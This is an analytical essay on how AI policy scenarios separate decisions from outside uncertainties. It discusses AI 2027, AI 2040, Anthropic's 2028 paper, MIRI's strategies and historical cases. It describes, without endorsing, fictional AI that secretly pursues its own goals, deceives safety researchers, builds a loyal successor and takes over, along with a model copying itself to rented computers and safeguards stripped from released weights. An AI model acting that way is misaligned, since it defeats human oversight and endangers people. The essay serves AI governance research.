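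The two endings don't show what EthosAI's ban would have done, because both start from the presidents' compromise. In "Licensed Utopia", researchers find ways to detect deception and keep advanced systems under control, while in "Unstable Pause" this research falls behind. The pair is useful for testing the compromise under good and bad luck, but a president who wanted to compare it with the ban would need two more endings, both starting from the ban.

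Even the difference in luck comes partly from decisions. In "Unstable Pause", much of the trouble comes from "a recent shift in the training process", after which most leading systems no longer reason in text that people can read. Developers choose how to train their systems, so a regulator could ask them to keep the reasoning readable, but the phrase makes the shift sound like something outside anyone's control.

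"Plateau" has a similar problem. Its endings split over whether one company's enormous training run works, an outcome nobody controls. In "A Bright Winter" the run disappoints. In "Decentralised Mayhem" it succeeds, a rival publishes the weights of a comparable model, and governments decline to intervene. A research collective then breaks the model's safeguards, unrestricted versions spread online, and hackers use them for a wave of attacks. Neither ending shows the same breakthrough under strict rules, so readers can't tell from comparing them how much of the damage governments could have prevented.

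The authors did make one decision more visible during drafting. They first assumed that an AI arms race would lead to acute conflict. After experts pointed out that states might show more restraint, they wrote separate endings for open conflict and a long standoff. Under the original assumption, readers would have had little reason to ask what each government could do to keep a race from turning into a war.

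Cass-Beggs and da Mota show that authors can also name the decision-makers after presenting the scenarios. Their three variables are how fast AI improves, how reliably people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier, none of which specifies who decides. But their report pairs every scenario with a possible response. For uncontrollable superintelligence, the response is international cooperation to prevent anyone from building it. The report places special responsibility on the governments with authority over the leading companies, and advises other governments to lay the foundations for an agreement if the governments with that authority will not cooperate. A reader of the whole report would be unlikely to conclude that coping is the only option.

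### Does inevitability discourage action?

Whether readers stop asking who should act is a question about psychology, and a scenario's wording is only weak evidence about it. Departments have used the earlier UK scenarios to stress-test policies, but this doesn't settle the question, because a department could test a plan either for coping with weak cooperation or for strengthening it.

Researchers could get better evidence by randomly assigning officials to read one of two versions of the same story. One group might read that safety "was deprioritised", and the other that three companies cut their safety testing and the US government allowed it. The officials would then list what their own government should do. If the argument is right, those who read the version that names no actors should suggest more ways to limit the damage and fewer ways to change the companies' or the US government's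 behaviour.

The researchers would have to test inevitability separately, because a scenario can leave out the actors without seeming inevitable. For example, "Coordination may improve" leaves the future open but omits who would improve it. A scenario can also name the decision-maker and still present the decision as inevitable, as in "The president is certain to reject the treaty." Calling a race inevitable might persuade some officials to give up on a treaty and alarm others into working harder for one.

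None of the five scenario sets is a confident prediction. GO-Science and the Centre for Future Generations both declined to give their scenarios probabilities, and Pavel and colleagues deliberately included low-probability futures. If readers still conclude that a race can't be stopped, one reason might be that every future they were shown contains one. In the UK set, for example, even the best end of the cooperation axis includes strategic competition and military AI.

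### Two opposite errors

The reverse mistake is to treat something that nobody controls as a choice. Kilian and colleagues' "control" group includes a dimension for whether today's safety techniques will work on much more advanced systems or researchers will need new ones. A government can fund research on this, but it can't decide the answer. If it treats the answer as a policy choice, it may promise safety that nobody knows how to deliver.

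A scenario axis can also hide who decides in a race between AI labs. If the labs face a prisoner's dilemma, telling one of them to "choose cooperation" would be poor advice unless somebody also changed its incentives or its rivals' behaviour. A scenario can fairly call the result of many separate decisions "race dynamics" if it also explains who makes those decisions and why.

RAND's separate model of the race to AGI treats acceleration as a strategic choice. RAND uses it to suggest that developers will have reasons to hurry "until coordination mechanisms are designed" based on a shared understanding of the risks, which is why good intentions may not be enough. But RAND doesn't specify who would design the mechanisms, and a government reading the phrase might reasonably wonder whether RAND means that government.

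Leaving out policy can also hide decisions. If no government acts in any scenario, technology alone seems to determine the future, even though doing nothing is also a choice. GO-Science partly guards against this by leaving out only UK policy and by warning that AI could cause serious harm "without government intervention". A department should therefore treat UK inaction as a baseline for comparison, not as a prediction.

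*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) notes that the UK scenarios focus on possible worlds and not on action. It argues that states need to know before a crisis who will act, and with what authority, resources and expertise. For example, officials should already know who would detect an unreleased model copying itself to rented computers, which agency would take charge, whom that agency should consult, and what law would let it order a shutdown.

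Mengesha and colleagues tried to answer such questions by rating the capabilities a government would need in a range of AI crises. Each of their crises fits at least two of the five UK scenarios, so a department could use both exercises together. Their pilot covered only 13 of 65 government capabilities, and none received more than two ratings. They tentatively found that existing institutions are better prepared for biological and cyber attacks involving AI than for a loss of control over AI or a dangerous concentration of power.

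## When scenarios presuppose the recommended policy

A scenario set can name everyone who makes a decision and still not help readers judge that decision, if its authors define the good future as the one where a government adopted the policy they recommend. Whether each scenario ends well then depends only on whether it includes the policy. The policy may be excellent, but the set can't test it because none of the scenarios could count against it.

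The problem gets worse when a scenario bundles a policy with outside conditions, as the oil company's two stories about its refinery did. A hypothetical example about export controls shows how much credit a policy can get for the effects of those conditions.

### Eighteen months of credit

Suppose the US government is deciding whether to tighten its export controls on AI chips. It wants American labs to be as far ahead of Chinese labs as possible in 2028. It doesn't know whether Chinese companies will be able to make good AI chips in large numbers by then. The table gives the American lead in months.

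| | Chinese chipmaking stays weak | Chinese chipmaking grows strong |
|---|---|---|
| **US tightens controls** | 18 | 4 |
| **US does not tighten controls** | 8 | 0 |

Tightening the controls adds 10 months to the lead if Chinese chipmaking stays weak and 4 months if it grows strong. An advocate of tighter controls might write only two stories, one with a lead of 18 months and one with no lead at all. Readers would conclude that the policy is worth 18 months. But some of that gap comes from Chinese chipmaking, and the size of its share depends on which change we count first:

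18 − 0 = (18 − 8) + (8 − 0) = 10 from the controls + 8 from weak chipmaking

18 − 0 = (18 − 4) + (4 − 0) = 14 from weak chipmaking + 4 from the controls

The controls add no more than 10 months on either count. An opponent could reverse the trick by pairing tighter controls with strong Chinese chipmaking (4 months) and existing controls with weak chipmaking (8 months). Every number in both pairs is correct, but the tighter controls would then seem to lose the United States four months.

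The error matters because controls have costs, such as lost sales for American chipmakers. If the government would accept those costs for six extra months of lead, it should tighten the controls when Chinese chipmaking is weak and leave them unchanged when it is strong, but the government couldn't learn this from either pair of stories.

An author can avoid bundling by keeping Chinese chipmaking weak in both stories and comparing 18 months with 8. The ten-month difference is correct for that world, but the policy works best there, so readers still don't learn how it would do in less favorable conditions. Two well-known pairs of AI futures are closer to this approach than to the crude comparison of 18 months with 0.

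### Anthropic's two futures for 2028

*2028* (2026), a policy paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes two futures for competition between the United States and China. In the first, US policymakers close loopholes in the export controls, stop Chinese labs from copying American models, and speed up the use of AI in democracies. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the second, US policymakers loosen the controls or fail to act. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China's government uses AI to strengthen its cyber forces and its influence abroad. Anthropic then lists the measures it supports "to ensure we land in scenario one".

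Chinese chipmaking is weak in both futures. With tighter controls, China's chipmakers are still years behind. Without them, Chinese labs have nearly caught up despite "a weak semiconductor production capacity", by smuggling chips, renting computing power abroad and copying American models. In the invented table, this would be comparing 18 months with 8, so Anthropic does not attribute to the controls a difference caused by chipmaking.

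Its future without tighter controls has a different flaw. It covers a government that does nothing new and also one that loosens the controls, and the story itself includes some loosening. Keeping the controls as they are, which is the obvious alternative to tightening them, has no future of its own. The pair also leaves out several combinations that a policymaker would want to see:

- The United States tightens the controls, and Chinese chipmaking grows strong anyway.
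- The United States does not tighten them, and Chinese chipmaking grows strong.
- The United States passes tighter rules, but smugglers and copiers get round them.
- The United States does not tighten the controls, and Chinese labs fall further behind because they can't get enough computing power.
- The United States tightens the controls and gains a long lead, but China puts its slightly weaker models to use faster.

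Anthropic's own evidence makes the last two hard to dismiss. The company reports that the gap in computing power already seems to be widening and that executives at leading Chinese labs fear falling further behind. It also warns that if China adopts AI faster, the benefits could outweigh the disadvantage of weaker models. Beijing's adoption campaign succeeds only in the scenario without tighter controls, although Beijing could run it whatever Washington does about chips.

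The two scenarios also can't show which American measures cause the difference in outcomes, since policymakers adopt all of them in one and none in the other. Anthropic notes that a lab needs a certain amount of computing power to copy a stronger model effectively. Chip controls might therefore reduce copying even without a new law against it, but readers would need a third scenario to see by how much.

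Elsewhere in the paper, Anthropic argues that strong Chinese chipmaking is unlikely. Beijing started its big chip programmes years before the United States restricted exports, and Chinese chipmakers still lack the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and can't make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei's total output of computing power is 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

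This is a reasonable defence of leaving out a condition, particularly for a date only two years away. It gives readers evidence they can check. But it concerns how likely strong chipmaking is, so readers can't use it to judge what the controls would achieve if the forecast were wrong.

Anthropic also mentions the worry that controls could push China to build its own chip industry faster. Chipmaking would then depend partly on the policy, and comparing options under fixed conditions would no longer be enough. The invented numbers can be adapted to cover this. Suppose Chinese chipmaking has a 20 percent chance of growing strong if the United States does not tighten the controls. The average lead is then 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4 months. If a is the chance of strong chipmaking under tighter controls, the average lead with them is:

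18(1 − a) + 4a = 18 − 14a

This falls below 6.4 months only when a is above about 83 percent. On these numbers, the controls would backfire only if they raised the chance of strong Chinese chipmaking from 20 percent to above that level. An advocate who showed such a calculation with real estimates would have a stronger case than one whose scenarios left out the possibility of backfiring.

Anthropic has an interest in the policy. Chinese labs compete with it, and in February 2026 it accused three of them of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its Claude models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. The paper came out on 14 May 2026, during President Trump's visit to China and while Congress was debating chip exports. This doesn't make Anthropic's argument wrong, but it gives readers a good reason to ask for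 the unfavourable combinations, which an author with a stake in the policy is least likely to write.

### The two endings of AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) describe OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its AI research. They based the scenario on trends, war games and expert feedback, and presented it as their best guess, though they thought progress in 2027 could plausibly be about five times slower or faster. By autumn 2027, OpenBrain's model Agent-4 does research better than people and secretly pursues its own goals. The company's safety researchers find signs of this, and somebody leaks their findings to the press. A committee of company leaders and government officials then has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 or slow down and investigate.

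The story splits at that decision. In the race ending, the committee carries on, and Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4. The successor wins the trust of nearly everyone in power and eventually kills almost all humans. In the slowdown ending, researchers catch Agent-4 deceiving them, shut it down, and replace it with models whose reasoning people can read. Humans stay in control, although a small group ends up with enormous power.

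The design is careful in one respect. Both endings share every event up to the decision, and Agent-4 has the same hidden goals in each, so a reader can't attribute the difference between them to a better starting position.

But other things besides the committee's decision help in the slowdown ending. The president separately decides to make rival American companies give most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which keeps it ahead of China while it investigates. Outside experts join the safety team, which follows fairly naturally from slowing down. The new training methods then work within months and still produce very capable models, an outcome nobody could have chosen.

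In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a review of the team's later work, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the slowdown ending a "hail mary pass", after the desperate long throw in American football. He thinks the authors made things turn out well to show that a good result was possible in theory. They had said much the same in a note attached to the ending, where they warn that they don't endorse many of the actions in it and that its technical assumptions are optimistic.

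Both endings seem to take place in a world where alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people want, is so hard that racing kills nearly everyone, yet easy enough to solve during a short delay. The committee could race and survive if alignment were easier, and a few months of extra work would save nobody if it were harder. The authors chose the conditions under which the decision matters most, much as Anthropic did with Chinese chipmaking.

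Later estimates by Eli Lifland, one of the authors, suggest how common those conditions might be. Hamamoto (2026) reports in *What Is AI 2040?* that Lifland puts the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent if American labs race and 40 percent if the leading lab uses part of its lead for safety. The team refers readers to the race and slowdown endings of *AI 2027* to see how those two plans continue.

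If slowing down never turns a safe future into a disaster, then out of 100 futures, humans stay in control in 25 and lose control in 60 whatever the lab does. The lab's decision changes the result in the other 15. *AI 2027* depicts one of those 15, so a reader who judged by its two endings alone would think that slowing down decides the outcome. The estimates match the scenario only roughly, because the later plan starts from a different year and doesn't include the forced transfer of computing power. Still, they point to two missing stories, a slowdown that fails and a race that people survive.

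### AI 2040 and its rival plans

In July 2026 much the same team published AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", a scenario about what governments should do. The team introduces it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the United States proposes a joint slowdown to China in 2029, and China accepts. The two countries count each other's AI chips, pause training new models, and later resume slowly under inspection. In the mid-2030s they hold AI at the level of the best human experts for several years to work on alignment. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at everything, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

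In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of Plan A, explains that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while its rivals "still have to behave in believable ways". Because the main intended readers are US policymakers, these rules come close to separating a decision variable from external uncertainties. The authors fix what those readers can choose and try to predict how everyone else would respond.

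Critics argue that *AI 2040* also assumes outcomes its users can't choose. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman points out that a president does not control Congress, the courts, the states or privately owned labs, and that the Senate has to consent to formal treaties. He writes that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy "cannot simply stipulate the political transformation on which that ...". Congressional consent is therefore an external uncertainty for a president.

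The Consortium, the international body in the story, raises a similar problem. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it. American regulators want a ban, but Chinese regulators think the work is safe. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other, and then Xi Jinping agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that readers can't tell whether the story's authors predict that the Consortium would decide wisely or merely hope so. One of the authors replied that even a loosely organised deal would be a big improvement on having none. That may be true, but China's half of the decision is still an external uncertainty, and a set of scenarios that tested the plan would need a version where Xi refuses.

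It is also uncertain whether China would agree to the deal in the first place. Alexander thinks it would, because Beijing would share many of Washington's fears and would be losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. The essay doubts that China will fall behind, or that its leaders would see themselves as doomed if it did. Alexander conceded that a closer race would weaken China's motive, but replied that it would also give the United States more reason to want a deal. Friedman thinks agreement is less likely, because Washington would refuse to give China the access to American research that would attract it. All three positions depend partly on how far ahead the United States is in 2029, and the main story uses only one value for that lead.

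The team compared options more than these criticisms might suggest. It sketched several other plans, and Lifland estimated how most of them would turn out if the United States tried each one from early 2029. Hamamoto reports these estimates and the range of probabilities that five of the authors gave for each plan happening.

| Plan | What happens | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
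|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | The US and China agree on a verified slowdown | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| **B** | The US sabotages Chinese AI projects and spends the extra time on safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| **C+** | The US slows its own labs by regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| **C** | The leading lab spends part of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| **D** | The labs race at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
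| **S** | Countries halt work on more capable AI indefinitely | No estimate | No estimate | No separate estimate |

Every plan starts at the same time in the same world, so the estimates for takeover and for a great future avoid the error of comparing 18 months with 0. The recommended plan can also fail, with an estimated 28 percent chance of a takeover. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if Plan A goes ahead. Advocates who only wanted to promote a policy would probably not publish such numbers.

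Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures, though he is confident that Plan A is much better than plans B, C and D. A more serious limitation is that each figure averages over outside conditions, which the authors disagree about. Kokotajlo puts the chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan D at 10 percent, while his co-author Ryan Greenblatt puts it at 55 percent. The authors' individual estimates for Plan A all fall between 70 and 81 percent. Moving from Plan D to Plan A therefore raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by at least 60 percentage points in Kokotajlo's view and by at most 26 in Greenblatt's. Both would choose Plan A, but a government that had to give up a great deal to get it would want to know who was right about the danger of racing.

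The 3 to 15 percent odds in the table's last column cover both whether Washington would pursue the plan and whether China would agree to it. In Axios' *First look*, Kokotajlo defended publishing an unlikely plan, saying "it's still good to recommend what would actually be good". He is right about Washington's part, since a president shouldn't reject an option because presidents seem unlikely to choose it. But no American president decides whether China agrees. The useful figure for the White House is the chance that China would accept a serious American offer, which the table doesn't include.

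The plans also combine several choices. Under Plan B, the government takes over the AI companies by merging the major American labs' work into a single project under the president, but the United States also sabotages Chinese projects. None of the plans combines a government takeover with a deal with China. A commenter on the announcement, who complained that the team never considered a takeover despite strong political reasons for one, suspects that a deal would require it. Plans C and C+ are easier to learn from because they differ mainly in whether the government regulates at home. Lifland credits that regulation with an estimated five percentage points.

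### MIRI's four strategies

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI work, went further in 2025 and defined a whole scenario set by what governments do. It has four scenarios:

- In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development, and eventually use them.
- In "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide.
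- In "Light-Touch", governments leave the companies largely alone, much as they did in 2025.
- In "Threat of Sabotage", countries hold back each other's AI projects by attacking them or threatening to.

MIRI openly favours "Off Switch and Halt" and considers the risk of catastrophe in the other three scenarios unacceptable. It bases those judgements on a premise held fixed across all four, that people don't yet know how to control very advanced AI and won't learn in time without a halt. Someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy would rank the scenarios differently, and nothing in them could change that person's mind. MIRI mainly uses the scenarios to sort questions for future research, such as how inspectors could monitor large computing sites, and they suit that purpose well.

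MIRI does make one argument that applies outside its preferred condition. Governments that could monitor AI projects and enforce limits on them would also be better protected against terrorism and international instability, so the off switch should appeal even to people who don't worry about alignment, though the halt itself would not. By separating the ability to stop from the decision to stop, MIRI identifies a policy that could do well whether alignment is hard or easy. That is much more useful to an undecided government than a scenario in which the halt succeeds.

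The AI Futures Project and MIRI disagree less than their recommendations suggest. The project sympathizes with an indefinite halt, its Plan S, and thinks it might even be better than Plan A. It doesn't recommend Plan S because it expects a halt to collapse within a decade or so, after which the race would resume with little progress on safety. MIRI's Nate Soares, whom Zvi quotes, doubts that Plan A would work as written, because people working with AI on alignment would probably reach wrong answers and keep going. He hopes that attempting it would at least persuade leaders to switch to a halt.

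According to Hamamoto, *AI 2040* concludes that the choice between the two plans depends on how long a US-China deal would last and how hard alignment is. Both are external uncertainties for an American policymaker, though good diplomacy might make a deal last longer. They would make better axes than the plans themselves. If alignment takes thirty years and a deal can last that long, a halt looks attractive. If the deal would break down after ten years, the amount of safety research completed before then matters more, which favours Plan A. Neither organisation has written its stories around these conditions, so readers have to work out the combinations themselves.

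### Whether a label is enough

The U.S. Climate Change Science Program's 2007 report on scenarios warned that people can misuse them to support "a decision already made for other reasons". Authors who announce their recommendation at the start partly address this concern. The introduction to *AI 2040* makes clear that Plan A is a recommendation, not a neutral forecast. Anthropic likewise states its policy aims openly, and the note on the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* tells readers not to treat that ending as advice.

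A label can still leave readers unsure which parts of a scenario it covers. *AI 2040* explains that carrying out Plan A is a recommendation, while the plan's effects are predictions. The claim that the plan would work is therefore a forecast and needs the same evidence as any other. Richard Ngo, who advised the team and then criticised the result, called the scenario an "optimistic forecast", and Zvi reports that many readers had trouble separating hopes from expectations. The team published a supplement that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones, which should help careful readers, but Zvi expects most people to read only a few sentences about the plan in someone else's summary.

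Openly labelling a scenario as advocacy answers the complaint that its authors disguise advice as analysis, but it doesn't supply a missing comparison. Even if Anthropic had printed "advocacy" on every page, policymakers would still not know what the controls would do if China had a strong chip industry. *AI 2040* does more to fill such gaps. It compares its plan with alternatives and, as Zvi notes, also considers versions where China cheats aggressively or regulators approve flawed safety arguments. These versions test the recommended policy under bad conditions.

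Writing a scenario in which the policy succeeds can also be useful. *AI 2040* argues that many proposals prove unworkable once somebody tries to describe, step by step, how they would succeed. Plan A has to specify who counts the chips, how inspectors get into data centres, and what happens to chips that nobody can find, and critics can attack each answer. If a plan fails this exercise, it is probably a bad one. Passing means that it has at least one believable route to success, which is what backcasting aims to find, but it may still fail in most other scenarios.

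Even a scenario in which the plan can fail is a poor test if the person judging the result overrules the failure. One example is the Japanese war games before the Battle of Midway, which the U.S. Climate Change Science Program cites. In May 1942, after the navy had approved the plan, officers rehearsed the attack aboard the battleship *Yamato*. According to a later memoir by two Japanese officers, American bombers attacked the Japanese carriers during the game, and the dice gave them nine hits, which sank the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was running the game, cut the hits to three, so that only the *Kaga* sank. He later allowed the *Kaga* to return for the next operation.

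Ugaki may have been right about the dice, since land-based American bombers hit none of the carriers in the real battle. But he also removed the one result that would have made the officers ask what to do if they lost carriers early. On 4 June, dive-bombers from American carriers fatally damaged the *Akagi*, the *Kaga* and two other Japanese carriers. The officers knew throughout the game that they were rehearsing their own navy's plan, but this did not make the test any harder.

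## Reasons to put choices inside scenarios

When scenarios describe only conditions their users can't control, the users may prepare well for the future but overlook how much of it they could change. French state planners in the 1960s therefore put the government's choices at the centre of their scenarios.

### Planning for a user that can shape events

The philosopher Gaston Berger founded the Centre d'Études Prospectives in 1957, and the French approach to scenarios that grew out of it became known as La Prospective. Pierre Massé, who headed the national planning agency, and the political thinker Bertrand de Jouvenel continued the work through the 1960s.

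The user was a government with considerable power over the country it was planning for. The aim, in de Jouvenel's words as quoted by Hughes, was to find "points of fulcrum on which we can exert pressure".

Suppose planners expect half the young people in a rural region to move to Paris within twenty years. If the government treats this as an external condition, it will plan more housing in Paris. A planner looking for a way to change the outcome might instead write one scenario in which the state opens a university in the region and one in which it doesn't, then ask how many young people stay in each. The scenarios have to include the university because the planners want to know whether it would affect how many people leave.

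The planners used the term "scientific utopias" for their shared pictures of a good future, which were meant to win other groups' consent. Companies later adopted La Prospective, and Michel Godet developed tools for assessing actors' strategies and the relationships between them. A company controls less than a state does, which may be why the approach came to focus more on other people's choices.

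### Backcasting step by step

Backcasting gives this search for levers a fixed procedure. Robinson (1990), in *Futures under glass*, proposed it for national studies of the environment and development that look 20 to 100 years ahead. His version has six steps, shown here for an invented country that wants to stop burning coal for electricity:

1. Set the purpose and scope. The team decides to study the country's electricity supply over the next 25 years.
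2. Turn the goals into targets and constraints. The country must burn no coal by year 25, avoid power cuts and keep bills within 10 percent of today's level.
3. Describe the present system, including what each power station produces and who uses the electricity.
4. Specify the exogenous variables, which the team takes as given, such as population growth and the world price of gas.
5. Build the scenario. The team works out what the system would look like at the end and at points along the way, and adjusts it until supply meets demand.
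6. Assess the effects on society, the economy and the environment, and compare them with the targets. If bills have risen by 20 percent, the team returns to the earlier steps and tries again.

The fourth step shows that planners can use backcasting and still separate their choices from outside conditions. A team could run the exercise once with expensive gas and once with cheap gas to see whether the same policies reach the target. If it uses only one gas price, it will know only that its policies work at that price.

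DPMC recommends backcasting when people don't know how to reach a goal or whether they can. It advises teams to identify a range of possible futures first, in a separate exercise, so that the future they want isn't just a projection of the present.

Robinson also argued that presenting a model's results as predictions obscures how far the future depends on political choices. Suppose a country uses 100 units of electricity a year, and a model projects growth of 3 percent a year. Demand reaches about 181 units after twenty years, so the government starts planning power stations for the extra 81. But the model assumes that efficiency standards for buildings and appliances stay the same. If tighter standards held growth to 1 percent, demand would reach only about 122 units. The government could avoid 59 of the 81 extra units by changing a policy that the forecast treats as fixed.

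Saglietti (2026) cites Robinson's earlier work to support the view that futures are "a matter of choice" as well as likelihood. His criticism is a good reason to show choices openly, but it doesn't require giving up modelling. The modellers could publish both figures and state the standards each assumes.

### The Mont Fleur scenarios

The best-known case for putting choices inside scenarios comes from South Africa. By 1991 the white minority government had released Nelson Mandela and legalised his party, the African National Congress (ANC), but the parties had not agreed on how to end apartheid. That year somebody asked Pieter le Roux, an economist at the University of the Western Cape, to organise another conference on the country's economic future. He and the political scientist Vincent Maphai instead brought together a team of 22 to write scenarios for 1992 to 2002.

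Global Business Network's *The Mont Fleur Scenarios*, a later reprint of the team's 1992 text, lists the team's members, who included Trevor Manuel and Tito Mboweni from the ANC's economics department, an economist from the rival Pan Africanist Congress, a trade union leader, and a senior manager at the Chamber of Mines. They took part as individuals, not as formal representatives of their organisations. Adam Kahane, a scenario planner from Shell, ran the workshops, which began in September 1991 at the Mont Fleur conference centre near Cape Town.

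The team cut 30 stories to nine and then to four, dropping those that seemed implausible or inconsistent. One rejected story had the Chinese army helping to liberate South Africa. Members could also raise ideas that their own parties would have found hard to discuss. For example, someone from the ANC proposed "The Chilean Option", a story about economic growth through repression.

The final stories branch at three questions:

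| Question | Story if the answer is no | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Do the negotiations produce a settlement? | **Ostrich** | The government forms an alliance with moderates and suppresses mass resistance. It probably has to negotiate again later, in worse conditions. |
| Is the transition rapid and decisive? | **Lame Duck** | Minority vetoes and a long period of enforced coalition leave the government unable to act, and investors hold back. |
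| Are the new government's policies sustainable? | **Icarus** | A popular government spends far more than it can afford. The economy booms for a year or two and then collapses. |

If the answer to all three questions is yes, the result is "Flight of the Flamingos", named after birds that take off slowly and fly together. The economy grows by an average of nearly 5 percent a year, and the incomes of the poorer classes grow by 6 to 9 percent. The three yes-or-no questions produce four stories rather than eight because each question arises only if the previous answer was yes.

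A foreign company deciding whether to invest in South Africa would have treated all three answers as external uncertainties. The negotiating parties could not, because they would largely decide the answers themselves. They could reach a settlement only by acting together, and Le Roux wrote that South Africans would "either fly together or crash together". A matrix built on the gold price and foreign sanctions would have left out what the parties were meeting to decide.

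The branches also matched choices that people in the negotiations favoured. Some in government and business hoped a deal with their allies would be enough, which leads to "Ostrich". The governing National Party wanted vetoes in a coalition government, which could lead to "Lame Duck". Many on the left expected public spending to end poverty quickly, which could lead to "Icarus". Since prominent left-wing economists had helped write "Icarus", the left could not easily dismiss it as propaganda from business.

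Galer (2004), in *Scenarios of change in South Africa*, concludes from this and two earlier South African exercises that companies usually have little control over the conditions in their scenarios, so they develop their options separately. In Galer's view, scenarios for a whole national community can include some of its options, although they must still take the rest of the world as given.

### What is known of its influence

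The team presented the scenarios to more than fifty groups, including the ANC's national executive. In *Learning from Experience*, Kahane (2010) argues that the scenarios helped change the party's economic thinking and avert an economic disaster. According to Kahane, ANC leaders had generally expected to redistribute money from rich whites to poor blacks. When Manuel and Mboweni presented "Icarus" to them, Joe Slovo, chair of the South African Communist Party, urged the others to take it seriously.

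Manuel later became finance minister, and Mboweni became governor of the central bank. At a banquet for his inauguration in 1999, Mboweni assured bankers, "We are not Icarus". By then, the ANC government had surprised many people by strictly controlling spending. Manuel said in 2000 that the path from Mont Fleur to the 1996 economic policy was "not a straight line", but that a fair amount of the policy went back to the scenarios.

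Most of this evidence comes from people who took part. Kahane ran the exercise, and his consulting firm sells similar ones. Galer notes that a history of Mont Fleur written for the UNDP also relied mainly on interviews with participants. Their accounts can show that they still remembered the stories, but not what they would have done without them.

Other influences pushed in the same direction. Another scenario team, sponsored by the financial companies Nedcor and Old Mutual, presented economic warnings to more than 45,000 people. Derek Keys, the white government's finance minister, shared a briefing on the economy that he had prepared for his own cabinet with Manuel and others during a Mont Fleur workshop. Manuel passed it on to Mandela, who recalled being frightened by it. The exercise may therefore have mattered as much for the people it brought together as for its scenarios.

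Some critics accept that such scenarios were influential but object to the result. The economist Sampie Terreblanche, whom Galer quotes, thought business promoted them to protect its own power and to warn a future government against rapid social spending. Galer sees some truth in this. Kahane made a more modest claim in his introduction to the reprinted scenarios than he did in 2010. He wrote that Mont Fleur did not resolve the crisis, but that it and the many other forums of the time helped create a shared vocabulary.

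### Futures for AI to aim at

The Foresight Institute published *AI Pathways*, a pair of scenarios for AI, in August 2025. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote them after interviewing experts, and asked what it would take to reach each future. In the "Tool AI" pathway, people get many of the benefits they expect from AGI by using powerful systems that have little ability to act on their own. The "d/acc" (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration) pathway relies on many local projects and on technologies that protect people.

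The institute describes the pathways as "not predictions or endorsements". The Future of Life Institute's podcast page *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025) introduces them as alternatives to "the default race toward AGI". Presenting alternatives is probably their main use, because people who have only read stories about a race may not realise that they have other options to weigh.

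The pathways are less clear about who would make the choices. A company can decide to build only tool-like systems, but it can't make its rivals do the same. A government testing the "Tool AI" approach would therefore want a story in which it restricts AI agents at home and another country builds them anyway. The institute also arranged for the forecasting platform Metaculus to ask how likely various milestones in the pathways are. These forecasts are useful for the many steps that a single reader can't control.

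### Letting players make the choices

Role-play exercises include choices without fixing them in advance, because the story depends on what the players do. In Intelligence Rising, which a group of academics has been developing since 2019, players act as government leaders and company executives while AI advances. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that the game's results support fears that runaway competition will lead to reckless adoption of unsafe technology.

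The findings come from what facilitators observed in 43 games over four years. Races tended to destabilise the game's world. Players often made international agreements but struggled to keep them, and cybersecurity mattered a great deal. Because these are facilitators' observations of players working within rules the designers wrote, the share of games that ended badly can't be used to estimate how likely a real disaster is. The games are better evidence of the kinds of pressure that can make players abandon an agreement they wanted.

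In a role-playing game, each player has decision variables and treats the other players' moves as external uncertainties. A written scenario with a "race" axis fixes everyone's moves in advance. In a game, someone playing an American official has to decide whether to trust the person playing China, and then finds out whether that decision was wise.

RAND's "Day After" exercises separate the choice from the conditions more strictly. The organisers set the crisis, and the players decide how to respond. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs in which players acted as a committee of the US National Security Council and recommended a government response. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another exercise in the series, in which the players'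 advice depended on how much time they thought the government had. Those who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing normal government procedures. The players disagreed partly about an external uncertainty, so better evidence about that advantage might have brought their advice closer together.

The value of an exercise as evidence also depends on who plays. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which fifteen to twenty senior officials at a time played cabinet members. Officials like these may well advise a real cabinet in a crisis. Students playing the same parts may learn a lot, but their choices are weaker evidence of what a government would do.

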